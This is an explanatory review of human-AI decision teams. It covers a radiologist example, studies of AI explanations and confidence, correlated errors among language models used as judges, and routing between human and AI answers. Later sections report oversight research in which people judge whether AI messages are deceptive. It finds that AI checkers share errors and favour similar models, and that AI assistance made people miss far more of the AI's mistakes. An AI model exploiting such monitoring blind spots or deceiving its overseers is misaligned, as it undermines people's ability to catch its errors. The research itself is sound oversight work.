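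The model of advice from Bansal's dissertation shows how that can happen. Suppose a correct decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and solving a case herself takes 0.5 off a radiologist's score. If she is right 90% of the time, she accepts advice with a confidence above 65%. One program is right on 80% of scans and always reports 80% confidence. She accepts all its advice, so 80% of her reports are right. Another program is right on only 75% of scans overall, with 99% accuracy on one half and 51% on the other, and it reports its confidence accurately. She accepts its advice on the first half and reads the second half herself, so 94.5% of her reports are right. Her average score per scan is 0.64 with the second program and 0.60 with the first.

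This advantage depends on her noticing the program's confidence and acting on it. A radiologist who accepted every answer from the second program would be right only 75% of the time, so an AI trained for a careful partner can be the worse choice for someone who doesn't check its confidence.

Amin and colleagues also recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss. This requires people's unassisted answers on many cases, along with the correct answers. Such records are expensive, and they describe particular people, so a program trained to catch what one hospital's senior radiologists miss may work poorly for its trainees. The program may also need retraining once the senior radiologists have learned from it.

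### Taking the human's answer first

Asking the radiologist to record her own reading before she sees the software's result keeps the software's errors from influencing it. As mentioned earlier, Columbia DBMI found that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first, which supports this order. This order also gives the hospital the data it needs to count joint errors. It cannot prevent her errors on the 90 scans she would misread anyway.

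The main drawback of having radiologists answer first is the time it takes. In Bansal's model, much of the benefit of advice comes from accepting it without solving the case, but a radiologist who answers first has to solve every case. Answering first may also make people reluctant to change their minds, as participants in the hotel-review experiment were, although that experiment didn't test another order. A hospital could limit the extra time by asking for a first reading only on the types of scan where the software is known to mislead people, plus a random sample of the rest.

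### Giving the partners different evidence

When two partners look at the same image, even a very good second reader may add little. The model of Amin and colleagues allows a rough calculation. Suppose an AI is as precise as the person, but she already knows two-thirds of its evidence. Even if she corrects perfectly for the overlap, the AI is worth no more to her than one with a fifth of its precision whose evidence is all new to her. If she ignores the overlap, an AI with less than a tenth of the precision would be just as useful, provided its evidence was all new to her.

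A hospital could have the software assess laboratory results and past records while the radiologist reads the image, then combine their findings before she signs the report. Amin and colleagues describe a similar division, in which the AI uses historical records and the doctor adds bedside observations. Separate evidence does not guarantee independent errors, because a rare form of a disease may look harmless in both the image and the blood test.

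Each partner is also likely to be less accurate with less evidence. Software that isn't given the image can't point to the tumour, so the radiologist loses an easy way to check its answer. Evidence that would be decisive when combined may seem unimportant when each partner has only half of it. It therefore makes more sense to separate the evidence for a first opinion than for the final decision.

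### Adding a third source

Adding a third voter and taking the majority cannot correct a joint error on a yes-or-no question, because the radiologist and the software already have two of the three votes. The third vote matters only on the 170 scans where they disagree. If the third voter were right on 85% of these, the team would make about 26 errors on them and still make all 90 joint errors. The total of about 116 is much better than 160.

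A third source can bring the error rate below the floor only if it examines cases on which the first two agree and its objection reopens the case. Suppose the hospital sends all 830 agreed scans to another reader who is 85% accurate and errs independently. That reader would object to about 77 of the 90 joint errors and 111 of the 740 correct reports. Someone would then have to settle 188 objections, most of them mistaken, perhaps with a further scan or a biopsy.

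#### A second AI as the checker

A second AI is the cheapest third source, but its errors are unlikely to be independent of the first one's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

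These shared errors bias models that check other models' answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, though the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test.

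Larger panels help less than their size suggests. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they hold about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

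All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. On 22 of these their wrong answers differed, which would at least have alerted a reviewer. On the other 29 they all gave the same wrong answer, so 9.1% of their 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the nine models were also equivalent to only about two independent judges on a second task with firmer answers.

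Newer models are more accurate but share even more of their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how hard weaker models found each question hardly changed the result. On these figures, when one such model makes a mistake, another will make it too about 60% of the time, so a second model used as a checker would catch only about four errors in ten.

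A weaker model may be the more independent checker, but it raises many more false alarms. In the same study, the correlation between leading models and small, openly available ones was only 0.07. A small model that is right 66% of the time would therefore disagree with a little over half of the leading model's errors. It would also wrongly disagree on about 30% of all questions, so nearly nine in ten of its disagreements would be false alarms. A second leading model catches fewer errors, but about half of its disagreements are correct.

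People may be better third readers of an AI's work than another AI. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the models on the same questions. The estimate assumes that annotators are interchangeable, and the answer key came from the same people, which may bias the result in their favour. Human and AI errors can also overlap, and the 2026 oversight studies measured this overlap. In the radiologist example, another radiologist trained at the same hospital might share more of her errors than a second program would.

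A hospital that cannot recheck every agreed scan can still estimate its error floor from a sample. If it sent a random 100 of the 830 agreed scans for thorough follow-up, it should expect to find about 11 wrong. Finding 11 would put the error rate among all agreed scans between roughly 6% and 19%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the 4% expected from independent errors is too low.

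## Which errors an intelligible AI can prevent

An intelligible AI should help the radiologist recognise its mistakes herself. A third reader or a biopsy can also reveal a mistake, even if nobody understands the software.

Weld and Bansal treat intelligibility as a matter of degree. The user should be able to predict how a change in the input would change the output, and to adjust that response reliably. They draw on philosophers who explain an event by asking what would have happened if its cause had been absent. For example, a program might judge whether a review is positive by adding up a weight for each word. Anyone who can see the weights can work out how the program would have judged the review without the word "awful", even if the program uses thousands of words.

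The right explanation also depends on which alternative the user has in mind. If software identifies a bird as an indigo bunting, the colour blue explains why it did not choose "chickadee", but not why it did not choose "denim pants". Similarly, evidence that something is on the scan won't help a radiologist who suspects scar tissue, because she needs to know why the software chose "tumour" over "scar".

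### The pneumonia model

Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and Weld and Bansal use it to show what a readable model can reveal. The model adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

y = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the predicted risk, in log odds, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is the extra contribution of a pair of features, such as age and cancer. A doctor can graph every contribution and see how the prediction would change if the patient were older. The pneumonia model had 56 of these components.

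One graph showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. If asthma's contribution were −0.3, for example, having asthma would multiply a patient's predicted odds of death by 0.74, other features being equal. Doctors would expect asthma to raise the risk, since it is a lung disease. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and concluded that patients with asthma had probably survived more often because they received prompt, aggressive treatment. The model had no feature for treatment, so the benefit appeared as an effect of asthma.

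The model would probably have badly underestimated the risk for a patient with untreated asthma. Counting its errors on the test data would not have revealed this, because it was highly accurate there. Weld and Bansal describe two repairs. An expert can set the asthma term to zero, or developers can add a feature for whether a lung specialist has seen the patient recently and retrain the model. The second repair seems better, because zero is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

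Other graphs were harder to judge, such as the one for age, where the predicted risk jumped at 86 and dropped sharply after 100. Weld and Bansal think these changes may reflect how aggressively doctors treat patients of those ages. A doctor can see that the changes are odd without knowing the correct risk.

In the asthma example, experts had time to examine the whole model and could change it. A radiologist reading a scan has to decide whether the AI's answer for that one scan is wrong, and she usually can't change the software.

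### Five conditions for preventing an error

For an explanation to prevent an AI's mistake from becoming the team's, five conditions have to hold:

1. The AI's answer is wrong.
2. The explanation exposes the mistake.
3. The person notices it.
4. The person knows better.
5. The person overrides the AI.

The case for intelligible AI is strongest for AI-only errors, where the AI is wrong and the person is right. Suppose the software gives a false all-clear and highlights the parts of the lung that influenced its answer. The radiologist has seen a shadow near the edge of the lung, notices that the highlights leave it out, and keeps her own reading. Since she is already right, the explanation prevents the error if it exposes the software's mistake, she notices the mistake, and she overrides the answer. If each step succeeded 80% of the time when the previous ones had, the explanation would prevent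 about half of AI-only errors (0.8³ = 0.51). At 60% each, it would prevent about a fifth.

Human-only errors don't meet the first condition, because the AI is right. An explanation can still help by changing the person's mind. For instance, if the radiologist has dismissed a tumour as scar tissue, the software might show her that the spot has grown since last year.

Joint errors don't meet the fourth condition, so the radiologist benefits only if distrusting the software leads her to recheck the scan and she finds what she missed. Experts can also help by repairing the model in advance. If the software then gets the scan right, the joint error becomes a human-only error, which good advice can correct.

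Explanations could be especially useful for catching AI-specific errors when the answer itself looks ordinary, such as when the software reports "no tumour" because of a hospital label in the corner of the image. But an answer based on a bad reason can still be correct, so someone who rejects every oddly explained answer will reject some correct ones.

### Explanations compared with confidence scores

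Explanations may also persuade people for no good reason. Weld and Bansal cite Koehler's finding that simply presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Weld and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this happens when people work with an AI. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's accuracy, but mostly when the AI was far better at the task than they were. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87% and the team 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will improve the team's accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content.

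The researchers therefore matched the AI's accuracy to people's. The AI was right 84% of the time on both beer and book reviews, while unassisted people in pilot tests were right 87% of the time on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. On law school admission questions, the AI was right 65% of the time and people 67%. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 remained in each condition after screening. Each person judged 50 reviews or answered 20 questions, and learned after each one whether they were right. They earned more for correct answers, with extra bonuses for high overall accuracy. On the reviews, nobody could earn the extra bonus by always following the AI.

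Some participants worked alone. The rest saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, with one of these additions:

- no explanation
- an explanation of the recommended answer
- an explanation of the top two answers
- an "adaptive" explanation, which covered the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

For the reviews, the explanations highlighted influential words or phrases. Software chose the highlights, except in one adaptive version, where a researcher chose them. For the law school questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments, including arguments for wrong answers.

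All the teams were more accurate on average than either the people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than showing only the AI's confidence score. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Teams that saw only a confidence score reached 89%, and those that also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88%. The differences on the other two tasks were not significant either, and explanations by a human expert did no better than those by software.

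On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. But on book reviews, the explanations improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews unaided, so seeing a few clear mistakes may have made them more careful.

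The confidence scores may have left little for the explanations to add. The AI misjudged eight of the 50 beer reviews, and seven of those were among the 25 on which it was less confident. Someone who followed the AI on the other 25 would get 24 right. If they judged the less confident half without the AI's help and got 82% right, they would score 89% overall, the same as the teams that saw only confidence scores. This estimate is rough because the reviews that were hard for the AI may also have been hard for people.

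Few participants seem to have used the explanations to look for mistakes. In a sample of written comments, 138 people mentioned using explanations. Of these, 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning and 29 to read faster. Participants' approval was also a poor guide to accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI useful when it came with the researcher's adaptive explanations, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, although the teams' accuracy did not differ significantly.

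#### The same total with different errors

Explanations can change which errors a team makes without changing its accuracy. Suppose the radiologist reading the 1,000 scans starts to see explanations and becomes more willing to accept the software's answers. Her errors of under-reliance fall from 30 to 20, but her errors of over-reliance rise from 40 to 50. With the 90 joint errors, the total is still 160.

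When the doctor and the software disagree, she accepts 82% of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones with explanations, compared with 73% and 67% without them. She can no longer tell good advice from bad, which she could do only slightly before. She makes ten new errors but avoids ten others, so a hospital that measured only accuracy would conclude that explanations made no difference. If the new errors are missed tumours and the avoided ones are false alarms, her patients are also worse off.

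Greater trust alone would not produce this result. The software is right in 110 of the 170 disagreements, so if she accepted its right and wrong answers 10 percentage points more often, she would correct 11 more of her own errors and adopt six more of the software's. The total stays at 160 only if the explanations increase her acceptance of wrong answers more than her acceptance of right ones.

The participants were crowd workers doing everyday tasks, and they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, so the experiments don't show that this happens to radiologists. But they do show that a reasonable explanation doesn't always make people better at catching mistakes.

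### Explanations that help people check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a team's decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Its main example is an AI that reports that a maze has a way out and highlights the path. Finding a path may take a long time, but following the highlighted one to check that it crosses no walls is quick. By contrast, highlighting the words that influenced an AI's judgement of a review shows something about how the AI reached its answer, but not whether the answer is correct.

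Fok and Weld listed 29 tests of AI explanations from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations in 24 of the tests did not let people verify the AI's recommendations. None of these 24 gave clear evidence that explanations produced complementarity, which means that the team is more accurate than either partner. Teams in three of them did achieve complementarity, but the AI's recommendations and confidence scores had produced it without explanations. In the other five tests, the explanations did allow verification and the teams achieved complementarity.

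The division is impressively clean, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. They also had only five successes, including a trivia study by Feng and Boyd-Graber. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* apparently classes that study as a failure because the AI alone was reportedly better than top trivia players.

Some answers are also easier to verify than others. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but an invalid path doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, if the software reports a tumour and marks where it is, the radiologist can examine that spot. If it reports no tumour, she would have to search the whole scan. Explanations that mark a location should therefore be more useful for catching false alarms than missed tumours.

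Explanations may also prevent errors without making the AI intelligible. Fok and Weld say it is largely irrelevant whether an explanation accurately describes the AI's reasoning. The highlighted path helps because it is evidence about the maze, even if the AI found it by chance and the user has no idea how the AI works. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes remedies for over-reliance that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves from those that help them understand the AI. The highlighted path is the first kind of remedy. The errors it prevents do not count as "preventable" in this classification, because the user understands the AI no better than before.

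#### The cost of checking

People may not check an AI's answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer without reading the explanation carefully. The researchers think this accounts for many of the earlier failures, including the one on law school questions, where following an argument is about as hard as answering the question.

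In five experiments, people solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, they over-relied on the AI just as much with explanations as without them. On harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, and the reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they earned more money for a correct one. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to follow or that came with hard mazes.

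Bansal's model of advice, with checking added as an option, gives a similar prediction. Suppose the radiologist can pay a cost k to find out for certain whether the software's yes-or-no answer is right. She then knows the correct answer, and checking is better than accepting the advice whenever

k < (1 − c)(1 + β).

When the penalty for a wrong decision, β, is 1 and the software's confidence, c, is 80%, checking is worthwhile if the effort it takes her is below 0.4, slightly less than the 0.5 for reading the scan alone. At 95% confidence, the limit falls to 0.1. As software becomes more reliable, checking has to take less effort, or a sensible user will stop doing it and miss the remaining mistakes.

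Fok and Weld count the maze research by Vasconcelos and colleagues as one of their five successes, so the two arguments rest partly on the same evidence. Mazes are also unusually easy to check.

Medical and legal decisions may allow only partial checking, such as comparing a case with similar ones. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues on two tasks, one with tabular data and one with text. Explanations that showed similar examples improved people's performance on both, whereas highlighting influential features did not. Similar cases give some evidence about the answer without proving it, so an explanation may be useful even if it doesn't allow full verification.

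### Explanations by language models

Language models can give reasons in fluent prose, which may be easier to follow than highlighted words but also more persuasive. Results from recent experiments are mixed.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations of varying persuasiveness made people rely more on an AI's predictions without meaningfully improving accuracy. People who saw only the predictions accepted right ones more often than wrong ones. With explanations, acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and sometimes more. Fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent. These patterns closely resemble the radiologist's 160 errors, although they come from exploratory analyses.

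*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people's accuracy on law school admission questions depended heavily on what they saw with the AI's answer. The AI was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 47.0% |
| Expert explanations | 55.5% |
| Language-model explanations | 72.5% |

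With the language model's explanations, people accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both rates were the highest of any group, so the explanations did more than increase trust. But people still answered incorrectly on more than half of the questions the AI got wrong. The recovery rate also combines AI-only errors with joint errors.

It is unclear why these explanations worked so well when the arguments in the 2021 experiments did not. One possibility is that the 2021 researchers deliberately wrote a good case even for wrong answers, whereas a language model's argument for a wrong answer may contain a flaw that a careful reader can find. If so, the benefit could shrink as models become better at arguing for wrong answers. The comparison group also did badly, since people who saw only the AI's answers would have been right more often if they had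 accepted all of them.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of advice from AI that combines several kinds of data, found a smaller gain. Plain-language explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 1.00 to 1.33, so the true benefit could be close to zero. The share of correct decisions rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. The explanations did not measurably reduce people's ability to override wrong advice.

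Language-model explanations can therefore prevent errors, but designers can't assume they will. The same explanation style may improve judgement on one task and only increase trust on another, so designers need to test each use separately.

### Knowing where the AI fails

A radiologist may not need an explanation for every answer if she knows which scans the software reads badly. Bansal and colleagues studied this kind of knowledge in their 2019 experiments. They define an AI's error boundary as the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. A user's mental model here is her idea of where that line runs.

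Participants played a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. For each object, participants could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that produced the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore earned money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The defects followed an arbitrary rule, so people could earn more only by learning when to trust Marvin.

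Most players improved with practice. In one game, the AI, Marvin, was wrong about every small circle. One player lost money by trusting Marvin on a small red circle and learned not to trust it on those, then lost more on small blue ones. After about 45 rounds and one more mistake on a red circle, the player worked out that colour didn't matter and made few mistakes from then on.

People scored higher when the error boundary was simple, such as "Marvin fails on red squares", than when it was more complex, such as "Marvin fails on red squares and small circles". Scores also tended to be lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

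The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin was always right outside the problem group and wrong on 70% or 85% of the objects within it, people gradually learned when to trust its answers. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the group and 15% of those outside, the share of people choosing the best action stayed close to half. The game's payments may explain part of this failure. Accepting Marvin's answer outside the problem group earned an average of 1 cent, down from 4, so people gained little by choosing the best action there.

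Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choose AI systems with simple and consistent error boundaries, even if they are slightly less accurate. This is sensible where users can act on what they learn. But the game gave every player access to the right answer, so it tested only whether they knew when to ask for it. Each condition also had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter, so the results may overstate how easily people learn.

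#### Teaching people about failures

Learning from mistakes is a poor option in a hospital, where each mistake affects a patient. An organisation could instead test the AI, look for patterns in its failures and teach users those patterns. When Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023, the training made people more accurate at classifying images with an AI's help, but not at answering exam questions with a language model's help.

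Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They began by checking whether there were patterns worth teaching, using two measures:

coverage = the AI's errors that fit the pattern ÷ all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit it.

A useful pattern covers many errors and relatively few correct answers. A pattern such as "difficult questions" might cover most errors but also many correct answers. Stringham and colleagues considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least one answer in three was wrong.

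They found such groups, but the number depended on the model. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2% of its errors. A user who learned to recognize that group perfectly would still have no warning of the other 88.8%.

The radiologist would gain even less than a reader might expect from the 11.2%. Suppose a pattern covers that share of the software's 150 errors and has an error ratio of 0.5. It then covers about 17 scans the software gets wrong and 34 it gets right. If the four combinations of right and wrong occur in the usual proportions, only about seven of the 17 are AI-only errors, and she currently adopts four or five of them. If she ignored the software on all 51 scans, she would avoid those four or five errors, but the software would no longer correct about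 three of her own, so her total errors would fall by only one or two.

Describing the patterns accurately was also difficult. Stringham and colleagues used an AI judge to rate how closely automatically generated descriptions matched known failure patterns, on a scale from 1 to 5. The method Mozannar and colleagues used never averaged more than 3.25. Descriptions that score 3 often omit important details and can mislead users. Showing a language model the errors and asking what they had in common often worked better, with average scores of up to 4.47.

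Finally, Stringham and colleagues questioned whether team accuracy was the right test of the training, because a user may correctly expect the AI to fail on a question and still be unable to answer it themselves. They therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI on each of 20 questions, taught them about its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen people became better at anticipating the AI's failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

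The training also made people worse at anticipating failures on some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, though it rose from 13% to 87% on global facts. They seem to have applied some descriptions to questions the descriptions did not fit. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the questions were the same before and after training, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

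#### How the AI works and when it fails

Teaching people how an AI works is different from teaching them when it fails, and can make their decisions worse. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people received different descriptions of an AI assistant and used it to write cover letters. The assistant occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. People understood the assistant better when given a description of its structure, but they also found it more usable and left more grammatical errors in their letters. The sample is small, but the result suggests that training should not be judged by how well people can describe the system.

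*Navigating AI Errors*, a human-factors study published in July 2026, notes that little research has compared how different patterns of AI error affect human-AI teams. The assembly-line game is still one of the few direct tests, and its simple rules are very different from the errors of a modern language model.

The table shows what intelligibility can do about each kind of error. It includes the case where both partners start with the right answer, because a confusing explanation can still lead to a wrong decision.

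| Starting point | Intelligibility can prevent a wrong decision if | It cannot prevent one if | It may cause or preserve one if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only error | the explanation gives the person evidence that changes her mind | she can't judge the evidence, or doesn't look at it | a poor explanation makes her reject the AI's right answer |
| AI-only error | she sees the mistake, or knows that the AI fails on such cases, and keeps her own answer | the mistake leaves no trace in the explanation and fits no pattern she knows | a convincing explanation makes her give up her right answer |
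| Joint error | doubt about the AI makes her look again and find the right answer, or experts repair the AI's fault beforehand | she only chooses between the two answers she has | a plausible explanation makes her less likely to look again |
| Both right | there is no error to prevent | there is no error to prevent | a strange explanation makes her abandon the right answer |

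## How the categories are used to evaluate teams

To find out which errors a team makes, an evaluator first collects unassisted answers from both partners on the same cases and sorts them into the two-by-two table. The evaluator then compares the team's accuracy with that of the better partner and that of the oracle, and looks for the cells that account for the gap between the team and the oracle.

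The radiologist and her software make 160 errors together, ten more than the software makes alone. The cells show that she could avoid 70 of those 160 errors by choosing better between her answer and the software's, so the comparison with the software alone is not enough reason for the hospital to drop her.

Even 1,000 scans give only rough estimates of the smaller cells. The 60 AI-only errors are consistent with a true rate from 4.7% to 7.6%. The comparison between the team and the software is less certain because it depends on the 50 scans where only one of them is right, the team on 20 and the software on 30. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

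The evaluator also has to decide whose unassisted answers to compare with the team's. If each person answers alone and then revises with the AI, the evaluator can see every right answer that person abandons and every wrong one they correct. If one group works alone and another works with the AI, nobody has to answer twice, but the evaluator can see only the net change.

Two studies from 2018 used parts of this approach. In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues compared people's judgements of which defendants would reoffend with those of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. The judgements differed, but combining them did not make predictions much more accurate. In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz used observations from people and from the AI system itself to describe the conditions in which the system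 fails.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compares only totals. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* summarises its findings: teams frequently outperformed people working alone, but on average did not outperform the better partner. The average effect was positive for creative tasks, such as generating images or text, and significantly negative for prediction tasks. A lack of useful disagreement can't by itself explain a negative average, because a team that always used the better partner's answer would score zero. Some teams must have discarded right answers from the better partner. The totals don't show whether they did so because they trusted the AI too much or too little.

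### Small gains from routing

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put 1,886 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people. The questions tested knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts and spotting deception. The researchers set aside 300 factual questions that the AI almost always answered correctly. They used 40% of the rest to tune their methods and the other 952 questions to test those methods. On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of the human raters was right 49.9% of the time.

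People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so perfect selection between their answers would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The researchers tried to achieve some of this gain by routing, which means choosing either the human's answer or the AI's for each item. One rule used the AI's answer unless the AI's confidence fell below a threshold.

The best rules reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four more correct answers out of 952. This was roughly a twentieth of the available gain. The methods used the AI's answer on about 93% to 99% of items. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

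The study cannot establish whether routing helped. Xu and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a larger effect, based on an earlier fact-checking study in which a combined system scored 89.3% and the AI alone 87.7%. They estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one they observed.

They also tested whether assistance could improve the human answers, using 122 test items from among those the AI was least confident about. Some people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

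Most of this improvement came from people adopting the AI's right answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the AI got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on items it got wrong. Since the AI was right on 38% of the items, about two-thirds of the total gain came from items where using the AI's answer would have been enough.

In a second form of assistance, the AI divided each question into smaller tasks, and people were asked to do the ones it was unsure about. This helped with some fact-finding and reading questions but produced no correct answers on the 17 deception items. For those items, the AI had created tasks about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

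### What total accuracy hid

Shi and colleagues, whose team included several of the same researchers, applied the approach to 3,957 AI safety items in a study published in October 2026. The 416 raters judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task. People were right and Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was wrong on 12.7% of items, so the oracle's accuracy was 12.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet's.

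The 12.7% comes from datasets that the researchers chose because a screening model scored below 70% on them. Evaluating complementarity requires tasks on which both partners make mistakes. The same AI would probably leave fewer errors for people to correct in a random sample of its everyday work, so the figure is not an estimate of how often people could correct an AI in oversight generally.

Still, people complemented each AI better than the other AI did. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, about the same as for the radiologist and her software, while the correlation between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60. On the test items, the oracle reached 78.1% to 79.1% when choosing between people and one of the models, but only 74.9% when choosing between the two models. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did,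 although they were less accurate overall.

#### Why routing failed

Routing captured little of this potential. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, with several routing rules for each. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better partner's. Choosing the rule this way overstates routing's accuracy, so a rule chosen in advance would probably do worse.

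The main difficulty was telling which answers were right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right answer in 73% of comparisons between one of its right answers and one of its wrong ones. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the human raters. Guessing would give 50%.

Some rules rarely or never used the human answer. People were right and Gemini was wrong on 418 of the 3,163 test items. One rule always chose Gemini's answer, so it got all 418 wrong. Another used the human answer on only 54 items and got 15 of the 418 right. A simpler rule, which used whichever side gave more consistent answers, got 86 right but also replaced nearly 60 of Gemini's right answers with wrong ones. Its net gain was 0.9 percentage points out of a possible 13.

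Confident mistakes were a particular problem for a rule that relied on consistency. On 39 unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so the rule gave no basis for overruling it.

#### Fewer corrections with assistance

In one form of assistance, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and without confidence scores. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, almost the same as the 62.5% for people working alone.

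The results look different when the items are split by whether Sonnet answered correctly on its own. The table shows the percentages of items implied by the published results.

| | People without assistance | People with Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| People right, Sonnet right | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| People right, Sonnet wrong | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| People wrong, Sonnet right | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| People wrong, Sonnet wrong | 22.0 | 27.6 |
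| People's accuracy | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Best possible choice between people and Sonnet | 78.0 | 72.4 |

On items that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. On items that Sonnet got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points, which raised overall accuracy by 4.8 points. The two changes almost cancelled out, so neither was visible in overall accuracy.

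For oversight, noticing Sonnet's mistakes matters more than agreeing with its correct answers, because an organisation that already has those answers gains nothing when people repeat them. The assisted group noticed 44% fewer of Sonnet's mistakes than people working alone did.

The other form of assistance used Gemini to break questions into smaller tasks and fill in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose modestly to 64.5%, but accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, much as it had with Sonnet.

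In both cases people tended to go along with the AI. On the lie-detection items, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in the answers to 96% of the smaller tasks, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

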